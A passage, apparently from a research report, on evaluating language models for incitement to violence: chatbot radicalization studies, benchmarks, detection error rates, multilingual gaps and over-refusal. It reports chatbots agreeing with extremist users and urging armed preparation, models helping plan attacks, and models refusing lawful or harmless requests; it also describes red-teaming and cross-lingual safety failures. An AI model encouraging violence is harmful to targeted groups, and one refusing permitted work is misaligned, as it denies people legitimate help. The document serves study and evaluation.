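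The chatbots did not become noticeably safer as the user became more extreme. Mainstream chatbots' average score was 1.8 for priming, 1.6 for reinforcement and 1.7 for behavioural escalation. All nine cases in which a mainstream chatbot was vague or uncritical about violence came from the last stage, when the user was already thinking about acting and a chatbot's answer probably matters most.

The analysts also labelled the kinds of harm in the higher-risk responses. Among the mainstream chatbots, they found 17 cases of conspiracy theories and eight that presented a threat as existential and urgent, all from Nomi. They found only one case of dehumanizing language, so a search for words such as "vermin" would have found almost nothing in these conversations.

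The risk scores are also hard to reconcile with Dukić and colleagues' statement that no chatbot encouraged violence. Arya recommended legal means, but about 60 responses scored a 5, the score for responses that encourage "violence, self-defence or coercive action". Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes one conversation from the study, about crime by migrants, in which Arya told the user "Arm your household now" and suggested forming a patrol of trusted white men. Like the Velmari announcement, Arya's advice tells people to prepare against a group presented as a threat, without telling them to attack it.

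The comparison between kinds of chatbot is less reliable than the main findings. The three *companions*, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner, produced 33 of the 54 higher-risk mainstream responses. But 22 of those came from Nomi, and another companion, Character.ai, had a lower average score than Gemini. The researchers also set up the companions' characters to be "edgy" and "judgement-free", which may have made them more likely to go along with a user. After two fixed opening messages, the analysts were free to press a chatbot wherever they saw a weakness, so the one-in-30 figure is not an estimate of what ordinary users would encounter.

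This study accounts for audience better than the tests of written text do, because its three stages describe the person the chatbot is talking to. The medium is always a private chat. The risk scores include the analysts' opinion of how close a reply might bring someone to harm, but Dukić and colleagues note that little data exists on how such conversations relate to what people later do.

### The Elevate benchmark

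The Elevate benchmark, which the Christchurch Call Foundation developed with Digital Public Square, also simulates vulnerable users. Mackenzie Rice told Jankowicz that the foundation has used it to test 11 chatbots for the risk that they would radicalize someone to violence. Windeler and Rice say they designed it because few studies had looked at long conversations, and because benchmarks such as XGUARD and ExtremeAIGC concentrated on people who set out to create extremist content.

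The simulated conversations include users who glorify terrorist attacks, want help arguing for violent extremism, or justify violence as a response to a grievance. These topics fit the part of Benesch's definition about *condoning* violence, which most other tests neglect. A user who praises a massacre of the Velmari may never hurt anyone, but a chatbot that agrees with him could make him more willing to tolerate another.

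Elevate's main advantage is that experts contributed to it. Its panel includes practitioners who work directly with people leaving violent extremism and who check whether the simulated users sound realistic. Experts also helped write the scoring criteria. Dukić and colleagues' analysts could adapt to each reply as a person would, but simulated users make it easier to test every chatbot the same way.

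Elevate's majority vote stops one unusually strict or lenient judge from deciding the result, but it can hide a disagreement that matters. Suppose five judges read a conversation about the Velmari, and only two know that people in the valley use a certain farming term to mean killing. If those two fail the chatbot and the other three see nothing wrong, the chatbot passes. Publishing how many judges voted each way, or recording the reasons for each vote, would reveal the problem.

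Like Dukić and colleagues, the foundation tests private conversations with one person, not replies that thousands of people read together.

### Tests of attack planning

The most widely reported figures about chatbots and violence come from a Center for Countering Digital Hate study of whether chatbots would help users plan attacks. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time to users who seemed to be planning school shootings, assassinations or synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Like the failure rate from Tech Against Terrorism's test, this figure does not estimate how often a model would write incitement.

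### One model, very different results

Several researchers tested GPT-4o, and their results range from almost complete refusal to almost complete compliance.

| Request | GPT-4o's result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda about a news subject | 99% of articles classed as propaganda | Jose and colleagues |
| Persuading a user of a controversial claim or conspiracy theory | Tried nearly every time | Kowal and colleagues |
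| Propaganda from a set of deliberately harmful requests | 20% fulfilled | Pandey and colleagues |
| Ten antisemitic or dangerous requests | No harmful content, by keyword search | ADL |

Some of this variation comes from the scoring, since a keyword search and a propaganda detector measure different things. The researchers may also have used different versions of the model. But the order makes sense, because GPT-4o complied less often the more openly a request referred to hatred or atrocity, and most often when the subject was ordinary politics.

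If that pattern holds for other models, some of the most dangerous texts may be among the easiest to obtain. The militia spokesman can ask for a short public safety notice in an official tone, without insulting anyone or mentioning killing. Such a request resembles those that GPT-4o nearly always fulfilled. Kowal and colleagues' figures for conspiracy theories suggest that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 could have the same weakness, although no study in the table tested a calm warning about an ethnic group.

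### Audience, medium and likelihood

Benesch's framework and the Rabat test both require an evaluator to consider more than the words. The table shows how far each test of language models does so.

| Test | What it scores | Audience | Medium | Likelihood of violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and colleagues | Whether the model did what the user asked | Named in some requests, never rated | Named in some requests, never rated | Not rated |
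| ADL | Refusals, disclaimers and keywords | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Jose and colleagues | Propaganda and its techniques | Not rated | Always an article | Not rated |
| Kowal and colleagues | Whether the model tried to persuade | One user, who objects in the published examples | Always a conversation | Not rated |
| Dukić and colleagues | How the chatbot responded to hateful views | One user, at three stages | Always a private chat | Part of the analysts' risk score |
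| Elevate | Conversations, against experts' criteria | One vulnerable user | Always a conversation | Only as far as the judges consider it |

No test in the table asks raters to judge the same output with different speakers, audiences or media, so none can show how much these factors affect the danger. From the articles Jose and colleagues have already collected, researchers could pick those that present a group of people as a threat and ask regional experts to rate each one in several stated contexts.

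The larger gap is that no existing test places a model in a public thread full of hostile users and scores what it posts there, although Grok's replies on X in July 2025 are one of the best-known failures of this kind. The existing tests cover models that write for someone else and models that talk to one person in private.

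## How often would such a test flag harmless text?

When dangerous outputs are rare, most of the texts a test flags will be harmless, even if the test seldom makes a mistake. In a hypothetical example, a model produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag 90 dangerous texts and 9,999 harmless ones, so under 1% of its flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the harmless outputs, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and about 47% of its flags would be right.

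The general formula uses the share of outputs that are dangerous (*p*), the test's recall (*r*) and its *false positive rate* (*f*), which is the share of harmless texts that it flags:

precision = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The table shows the precision of a test with 90% recall.

| Share of texts that are dangerous | Wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts | Wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless texts |
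|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.99% |

Both versions look almost perfect on a benchmark that is half dangerous text, although one raises 100 times as many false alarms as the other. Most benchmarks are also too small to tell them apart. With 500 harmless texts, the worse version would flag about five and the better one probably none. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was no higher than 0.01%, a tester would have to run about 30,000 harmless texts without a false alarm.

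False alarms can also make it hard to compare models. The worse version of the test would flag 1.01% of this model's outputs. It would flag 1.09% of the outputs of a model that produced dangerous text ten times as often, or 1,000 times in a million. A tester could subtract the expected false alarms, but an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate would be larger than the 0.08-point difference between the models.

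False flags are less of a problem when testers send a model mostly hostile requests. If one output in ten is dangerous, about 91% of the outputs the same test flags will be dangerous. False flags become a problem when a developer takes a judge model that did well on those requests and runs it on everyday use.

### Detection on real social media

The best evidence on rare events comes from research on hate speech, which is more common than incitement to mass violence. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from all those posted on one day in September 2022. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

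They then ran publicly available detectors on these tweets, on older academic datasets and on short sentences written to test particular skills. The detectors' *average precision*, which averages precision across different levels of recall, was 87.2% on the test sentences, 40% on the academic datasets and only 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of that drop occurs because hateful tweets are rare. A detector that guessed at random would score about 50% on a half-hateful dataset and 0.7% on these tweets. The detectors may not have wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless tweets, but a moderator reviewing the flags would still find that most were wrong.

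A commercial detector with good benchmark results has the same problem. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five moderation services on datasets that were half toxic. On one set of online comments, the Perspective API flagged 3.3% of the harmless comments and missed 20.9% of the toxic ones, so 96% of the comments it flagged were toxic. If only 0.7% of the comments were toxic and the error rates stayed the same, about 14% of the flagged comments would be toxic.

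People can check the flags, but the workload is large. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone, to catch more than 80% of the hate speech. Reviewing only 1% of tweets would catch 20–40% of the hate speech in most of the languages and countries studied. These estimates are for public detectors available in August 2024, and platforms may have better private ones.

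About a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive without being hateful, such as insults unrelated to the target's group. Others quoted hate speech. In one, the writer asked whether it was a certain political scientist who had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

### The harmless texts most at risk

A second test would remove most false alarms if its errors were independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 dangerous texts and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones that the first test flagged, raising precision from under 1% to about 45%. In practice, two tests are likely to wrongly flag the same harmless texts, because some closely resemble incitement.

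| Harmless text | Why a test might flag it | What a rater would need to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A court judgment on the militia's broadcast | It reprints the broadcast in full | The judges cite it as evidence |
| A Velmari survivor's testimony | It repeats the threats that neighbours shouted | The speaker is describing an attack on her own family |
| A history lesson | It contains propaganda | Questions and commentary surround the propaganda |
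| A news report | It says that violence is likely | It informs people of a danger without calling for an attack |
| A reply to the rumour about weapons | It repeats the rumour | It shows that the rumour is false |
| A chapter of a novel | A militia commander gives a rousing speech | A character is speaking, and the story shows the consequences |
| Training material for moderators | It consists largely of dangerous texts | Each text has a label and an explanation |
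| A furious speech by a Velmari politician | It accuses the government of murder | It demands resignations and a trial |

Moderators have already made such mistakes with speech by and for threatened groups. In August 2021, an Indigenous artist in North America posted a picture of a wampum belt, traditional shell art, about the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children. Facebook removed it as hate speech. The case involved the phrase "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", which comes from the history of forced assimilation. Meta later admitted the error in *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork*, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, overturned the removal. According to the Board's *Public Comment Appendix*, the artist called the removal censorship and said the work was important to documenting history.

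Such a test could also flag history lessons. Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, asked five models about four atrocities, including the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide, using questions based on common denialist claims. The models were mostly accurate about the Holocaust but more susceptible to denialist framing of the Cambodian genocide. A good answer has to discuss the claim to refute it, so a filter that blocked every mention of such claims would block correct answers along with false ones.

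The hardest case is an angry warning from the threatened group. A Velmari politician who says the militia is about to attack makes the same kind of claim the militia made in its announcement about the Velmari, and a rater can't tell from the wording which claim is true. Even a true warning could lead frightened people to strike first, so the rater can't judge the danger from its truth alone. The rater needs to know who is armed, and whether the speaker is asking people to flee, seek protection or attack.

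Fiction raises a different problem, because anyone can cut a commander's speech out of a novel and post it alone. A tester could score both the whole chapter and the speech by itself. The difference between the two scores would show how much the speech's safety depends on the surrounding story.

### Using hateful words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish between *using* words and *mentioning* them. Someone who says that bananas have a peel uses the word "bananas", while someone who says that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. Quoting another person also counts as mentioning. A court that reprints the militia's broadcast mentions a call to violence but does not make one.

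In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether software can tell hateful text from *counterspeech*, a reply that challenges it. They paired each hateful text with a counterspeech reply, which often repeated a few words of the original.

| System | Counterspeech wrongly flagged as hate | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
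| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

Confusion between use and mention seems to explain many of the false alarms. In tests on hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the counterspeech where it had mistaken a mention for a use, and 5% where it had classified the mention correctly. Instructions that explained the distinction reduced the errors. The models are old, and the margins of error on the hate speech results are mostly between five and ten percentage points, so the table is a poor guide to how often a current judge model would fail.

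Mentions may also be rarer in everyday replies than in these pairs. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024), toxicity scores hardly changed when researchers removed block quotations from counterspeech and replaced common slurs with "person". But a model used by teachers, lawyers and journalists probably quotes hateful language far more often than people arguing online do.

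Developers can train classifiers to judge a text by more than its alarming words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained on harmful prompts matched with harmless texts on the same topics. Each harmless text approaches its topic from one of nine legitimate angles, including law, history and journalism. A similar set for incitement would also need to cover survivors' testimony, fiction and political anger, which the nine angles do not include.

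Exempting every quotation would be a mistake, because the militia's newspaper could print an interview in which an elder says that the Velmari will attack, and add nothing to cast doubt on it. People arguing online also often leave out quotation marks, so their absence doesn't show that the writer endorses the words. The Rwanda tribunal's idea of critical distance works better because the rater has to judge how the text uses the quoted words. Platforms often consider the author's intention in their rules too, but *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (2025) finds a gap between those rules and what detection models can do.

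### Different systems, different verdicts

The number of false alarms depends heavily on the system used. On one dataset of short social media posts, the services that Hartmann and colleagues tested wrongly flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless ones. They often flagged a text because it named a group. In another dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong. Across that whole dataset, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75% of the toxic ones. A low false positive rate is therefore of little use unless the tester also reports how many toxic texts the system missed.

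For *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, and many added a call for exclusion or harm. The researchers changed only one element at a time, which let them compare how a system treated the same sentence about different groups.

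Mistral's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.94 out of 1, while Perspective gave them 0.51. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.94 for Mistral's service to 0.42 for OpenAI's. Services that score a sentence differently can still both flag it, because each company can set its own threshold. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything above 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.629. Mistral's higher threshold offsets some of the difference in scores, but probably not all of it, because its average for "woke people" was far above its threshold, while OpenAI's was barely above its own.

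Fasching and Lelkes also tested positive sentences without slurs. Most systems gave them an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise of white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.02. Mistral's high score may not be a false positive, because praise for a violent movement can be dangerous even without an insult. A test for incitement would need a definition that specifies whether such praise counts.

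The sentences were artificial, in English and without context, and the language models dated from 2024. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that Fasching and Lelkes are now investigating whether detection differs when a text includes incitement to violence, the most relevant comparison here. The problem persists in newer models. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that language models often disagree markedly about the same content.

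Some judge models refuse to give a verdict. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that GPT-5 refused to classify 22% of the posts in a hate speech classification task, including some that used hateful symbols in satire or to condemn hatred. Counting these refusals as flags would create false positives, but counting them as passes would miss real hate speech. It is better to report refusals separately and have a person review the posts.

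### When models refuse lawful requests

A test's false positives can cause over-refusal if a developer uses the test to train a model or filter its outputs. Since February 2024, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has assessed how willing chatbots are to discuss controversial subjects. In its late 2025 assessment, *"That Violates My Policies"*, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) put 64 lawful requests to each of eight models. Some asked for arguments supporting a position, and others asked for a Facebook post promoting it. The subjects included reparations for racism and responsibility for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

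| Model | Arguments supplied | Facebook posts written | All requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | 53% |

In February 2024 the acceptance rates were 36% for Anthropic's model, 46% for Google's and 71% for OpenAI's. Models seem to have become more open since then, but the researchers also added prompts, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. They sent each request only once, in English, and scored only the first reply.

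The gap between arguments and Facebook posts is relevant to incitement because a post is ready to publish. Some extra caution about posts is therefore reasonable, but these were lawful opinions on subjects of ordinary debate. A high acceptance rate also doesn't mean that a model is safe. Grok 4 had the highest rate in tests that began less than two months after Grok had praised Hitler on X.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they answered harmful ones unsafely. On a benchmark of borderline requests, the two rates were almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.03).

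| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata (7B) | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata did worse than Qwen on both measures, so refusing more does not guarantee safety. For any one model, though, a stricter threshold would probably still increase refusals of both kinds. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that Llama 3 refused to respond when a user said they were proud to be Jewish. Its successor, Llama 3.1, refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. An overall rate would hide this, so a test for incitement should report false positives separately for each group.

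Current models rarely fail the older over-refusal benchmarks. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the classic ones close to saturated, so they no longer distinguish well between models. But refusals are still common in fields where developers fear catastrophic misuse. On the harmless biology prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42%, although there were only 12 prompts, each repeated five times. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused nearly all of a test on diagnosing rare diseases that three other models attempted in full. A model that rarely refuses on an old benchmark can therefore still over-refuse severely in a particular field, though these results do not show how the models treat political speech.

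### Which mistake is worse?

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept that AI companies need safeguards against incitement to violence, but object to vague or disproportionate ones. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots to find information and write, so refusals to discuss lawful subjects can affect public debate. They argue that companies should follow international human rights law, under which a restriction on speech has to be the least intrusive way to achieve a legitimate aim. That standard supports a high threshold for flagging text, much like the law's high threshold for punishing speech. They acknowledge that this law doesn't bind companies and that its application to private chats is unclear.

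A refusal is much milder than a prosecution because the user can still write the text without the model. But that option does little to help a Velmari survivor who needs the model to translate her testimony for a court.

The main reply is that a missed text may lead to many deaths, while a teacher can usually rephrase a blocked request. This is a serious argument, but the expected harm from a missed text is smaller than the harm of a massacre, because someone has to spread the text to people who might act on it, and it has to achieve something that the militia's own writers could not. If one missed text in 10,000 contributed to a massacre that killed 200 people and would not have happened without it, the average would be 0.02 deaths per missed text. That is still far worse than a delayed lesson plan, but a false alarm can also lead to deaths if it blocks a human rights group's warning that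 the militia is about to attack.

If a judge model could give the true probability that a text is dangerous, the best threshold would follow from the two costs:

flag if probability > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a dangerous text is as bad as flagging a harmless one, the threshold for flagging a text is a 50% probability that it is dangerous. The threshold falls to about 9% if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and to about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times as bad. The scores that Fasching and Lelkes collected are not probabilities that a text is dangerous, so a tester would first have to check how often texts with a given score turn out to be dangerous.

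A hypothetical test could be run on the million outputs at either of two thresholds. At the low threshold, it catches 90% of the dangerous texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. At the high threshold, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.01%. Each false alarm counts as one unit of loss.

| Threshold | Missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
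| Lenient | 10 | 9,999 | 10,999 | 19,999 |
| High | 40 | 100 | 4,100 | 40,100 |

The lenient threshold is better only if a miss is at least about 330 times as bad as a false alarm. People who agree on the facts could still choose different thresholds because they disagree about that ratio. Testers should therefore publish results for several thresholds and state how bad they consider a miss, relative to a false alarm, in recommending one.

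The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. Reviewing a text takes a few minutes, while blocking it could silence a witness, so a developer can use a low threshold for review and a much higher one for blocking. At two minutes each, though, the 10,089 flags from the lenient setting would take about 336 hours to review.

The harm from each error and the share of dangerous texts both change over time. Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* that hate speech can become more common after events such as terror attacks. If fighting in the valley raised the share of dangerous outputs to one in 100, nearly half of the lenient test's flags would be right, and each miss would probably do more harm. That is a good reason to lower the threshold for review during a crisis, but a weaker reason to block more texts automatically, because journalists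 and Velmari leaders would most urgently need to warn people at that time.

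## Do the tests work in countries in conflict and in their languages?

The tests mostly do not work yet in countries in conflict or in their languages. Several language models that recognise hateful English well have done no better than guessing in the main languages of Ethiopia. During a war, the meaning of words can also change faster than developers update their software. A model can therefore get a reassuring score because the judge model could not read its outputs.

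### Detection in Ethiopian languages

Ethiopia fought a war in its northern region of Tigray from 2020 to 2022. In *From Detection to Counterspeech*, Chala (2026) recounts how journalists and civil society groups documented social media companies' failure to deal with inciting posts in Amharic and Afaan Oromo, the country's two most widely spoken languages.

Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, tested whether language models could detect hate speech. They collected TikTok and YouTube comments on videos by Ethiopian public figures who often attract abuse, and had fluent speakers label them. They then chose 1,000 posts, half of them hateful, in each of five categories: Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrigna, English, and English mixed with an Ethiopian language. Each of ten models received a definition of hate speech and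 six labelled examples, then classified every post, which is much the same task that a judge model performs in an incitement test.

On plain English posts, the models' accuracy ranged from 66% to 90.5%. In the three Ethiopian languages, it ranged from 36.5% to 53.9%, where random guessing would get about 50%. The counts in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model and language | Hateful posts flagged, of 500 | Harmless posts flagged, of 500 | F1 |
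|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 432 | 54 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o, mixed English | 74 | 38 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o, Amharic | 107 | 103 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o, Tigrigna | 159 | 187 | 37.6 |
| Mistral-7B, Afaan Oromo | 448 | 455 | 63.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Amharic | 500 | 486 | 67.3 |
| Flagging every post | 500 | 500 | 66.7 |

GPT-4o flagged about a fifth of the hateful Amharic posts and about a fifth of the harmless ones, so its flags were almost useless for telling them apart. It did nearly as badly on posts that mixed languages, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that some people mix languages to get past moderation.

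F1, the combined score of precision and recall, makes some of these results look respectable. A test that flags every post in a set that is half hateful has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%:

F1 = 2 × 50 × 100 ÷ (50 + 100) = 66.7

The highest F1 score in any of the Ethiopian languages was 67.29, by Mistral-7B on Amharic. The model got that score by flagging 986 of the 1,000 posts. The 14 it didn't flag were all harmless, which was the only evidence that it distinguished harmful posts from harmless ones.

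One weakness of the study is that most of its models date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers also ran the larger ones in a compressed form, which they say hurt performance in the Ethiopian languages, so the results don't show whether larger models would do better at full precision. The results table seems to contain copying errors. DeepSeek-7B and one of the Llama models have identical figures in Tigrigna and English, and each one's Amharic figures match the other's Afaan Oromo figures. These rows contain the highest accuracy for both Amharic and Afaan Oromo, 53.9%. Leaving them out would make the models look slightly worse, so the errors don't undermine the main finding.

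Ibrahim and colleagues also asked five models to write hateful posts about particular kinds of people, such as women of a named ethnic group. All five did so, although GPT-4o and Llama 3 hesitated first. The requests were in English, and two native English speakers judged the answers, so this part of the study doesn't show what the models would write in Amharic. It also doesn't report how often each model complied, only whether it did. The published examples are mostly insults and include no calls to violence.

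The two halves of the study are more worrying together because GPT-4o, as the judge in an Amharic test, would flag about 21% of a model's outputs whether all of them were hate speech or none were.

### Newer models and local classifiers

Some other tests have produced better results, but none repeats this one with newer models. *AfriHate* (2025) contains posts in 15 African languages that native speakers sorted into three classes. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) compares GPT-4o's scores on these posts with those of a much smaller model that researchers had trained further on African social media text.

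| Language | GPT-4o | Small adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 56.0 | 78.6 |
| Afaan Oromo | 53.5 | 74.1 |
| Tigrigna | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Somali | 68.5 | 55.6 |

Guessing among three classes would score about 33, so GPT-4o classified these posts better than chance. The adapted model did much better than GPT-4o in the Ethiopian languages but worse in Somali, so a tester has to compare the models in each language before choosing a judge.

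Chala tested a classifier of the same family on 838 Ethiopian posts from 2020 to 2025, a period that included the Tigray war and the assassination of the singer Hachalu Hundessa. In Amharic, it caught 64% of the hateful posts, and 91% of the posts it flagged were hateful. In Afaan Oromo, it caught only 45 of 266. The classifier had been trained only on the Amharic posts in *AfriHate*. The collection also includes Afaan Oromo posts, although Chala attributes the poor result to a lack of them. The result therefore shows how poorly a tool trained on one of a country's languages can work on another.

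These results also show why F1 scores from different tests are not comparable. The classifier's F1 on Amharic was 0.75. Flagging every post would have scored 0.83, because 70% of Chala's Amharic posts were hateful. But the classifier is more useful than that, since it wrongly flagged only 20 of the 139 harmless posts.

Translating everything into English may not solve the problem. Chala ran human translations of the posts through the Perspective API, which supports neither language, and it caught 52 of the 502 hateful posts it scored. Perspective measures toxicity, so a good judge model might do better on the same translations. But machine translation can lose the most important information. One person Chala interviewed showed how Facebook's translation of an Afaan Oromo post had mixed up who was acting against whom. This kind of error would ruin a test for accusation in a mirror, which depends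 on which group the text presents as the attacker.

Detecting that a post is hostile is also easier than identifying the form its hostility takes. In *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026), research teams competed to detect polarization, meaning sharp antagonism between groups, in 22 languages. Many used newer open models such as Gemma 3. The best systems often scored above 0.8 (macro F1) at detecting polarization. At naming its form, such as dehumanization or vilification, the best score was 0.58 in Amharic and 0.28 in Bengali, though it reached 0.82 in Urdu. A profile of Benesch's hallmarks would require the harder skill of identifying the form.

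Human labels are unreliable in some of these languages. The annotators' agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.59 for Amharic but only 0.13 for Burmese. The best Burmese system scored 0.89 in the competition's results table, but the accompanying text lists Burmese among the languages with poor results. Even if the table is right, the score is weak evidence that the system works, because the annotators barely agreed on the labels.

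### Refusals that do not carry over

The model that writes the text may also behave differently outside English. Some leading chatbots refuse nearly every English request to argue for serious violence, but developers do most of their safety training in English.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the effects of that training inside small open models. A model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and for harmless ones, and called the difference between the averages the refusal direction, *r*. They calculated the same difference, *d*, for Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, and measured how much of *r* it contained:

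share retained = (r · d) ÷ (r · r) × 100

A result of 100% would mean that harmful requests in the other language shift the model along the refusal direction as strongly as harmful English requests do. For literal translations into Amharic, it was 2% in Mistral, −1% in Qwen 2.5 and −7% in Llama. Swahili in Llama reached 27%, the highest of any combination. Rewriting the prompts in locally natural language made no consistent difference, so unfamiliar idioms cannot fully explain the low results. However, the researchers studied the models' internal signals, not their answers, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

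A low rate of harmful answers can also be misleading. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The models' rejection rates were as high as 69% in English and as low as zero in Yoruba. Many models still gave no harmful answer in Yoruba, because they had not understood the request and replied with something irrelevant. Aya 101, whose training covered African languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests.

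The study's native-speaking raters scored comprehension separately from harm, and an incitement test should do the same. Otherwise a model that can't write a usable announcement in the valley's language would get the same result as one that can but refuses. The first model may stop being safe as soon as a new version learns the language.

### Dialects and histories

A single language can also need several tests. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *MIRAGE*, designed a benchmark for how strongly models associate Muslims with violence. It has 1,200 prompts, each with versions that differ only in the person's identity, such as "Muslim" or "Christian". Translators put 400 of them into formal Arabic and the Egyptian, Levantine and Maghrebi dialects. Some tests also give the model recent news about a conflict, and the measure is simple:

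effect of conflict news = violent answers with recent conflict news − violent answers with neutral news

The paper calls its results "illustrative placeholders", so they are not evidence of bias, even though its abstract reports them as findings. The benchmark also measures prejudice rather than incitement, but its design would suit an incitement test well. A tester could request the same announcement in several dialects, with and without news of a clash, and see whether the model's warnings about the Velmari become more alarming.

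Propaganda often draws on past wrongs, so it matters whether a chatbot gives both sides of a conflict the same history. In *High-Risk Memories*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They compared the 666 answers with accounts based on historians' work.

No chatbot gave fully accurate answers more than about half the time in any language tested. Bard was almost twice as likely to be wrong in Russian as in Ukrainian or English, and it added false claims, including quotations from invented witnesses, when answering more than half of the questions. When asked about atrocities against Ukrainians, Bing Chat included a moral judgment in over 60% of its answers in Ukrainian but in none of its answers in English.

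The researchers collected the answers in September 2023 from early chatbots, so the error rates are a poor guide to those of current ones. They also took only one answer to each question. The method is still worth repeating, because a test that only counted hateful sentences would miss a chatbot that gave each side a different account of who had massacred whom.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook's record in Myanmar is the main precedent for a technology company failing in a country close to mass violence. In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) examines Facebook's responsibility and the military's role in spreading anti-Rohingya content on the platform. Amnesty notes that UN investigators had already called Facebook's role in the violence "significant".

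Fortune (2022) reports that for years Meta described Facebook as a neutral platform that malicious people had misused. Amnesty International rejects this, saying that Meta's algorithms actively promoted content that incited violence and so substantially increased the risk of violence. The Diplomat's *Meta Should Pay Reparations to Rohingya Refugees, Rights Group Says* (2022) reports that Meta has removed the pages of senior military figures, including Min Aung Hlaing, who later led the junta. In late 2018, Meta also admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using Facebook to incite offline violence.

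Meta admitted failing to remove other people's posts, but Amnesty International alleges that Meta's own ranking system spread hostility. A company can respond to the first problem with more moderators and better filters. Filters help less with the second, because a ranking system can also promote hostile posts that break no rule. Amnesty did not judge whether individual posts amounted to incitement, although it says that many of its examples would meet the legal threshold.

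The same division applies to a chatbot that posts in public. A tester can score its posts, but needs the platform's data to know how widely the platform spreads them. Without those data, the tester should at least score each post for both a small and a very large audience.

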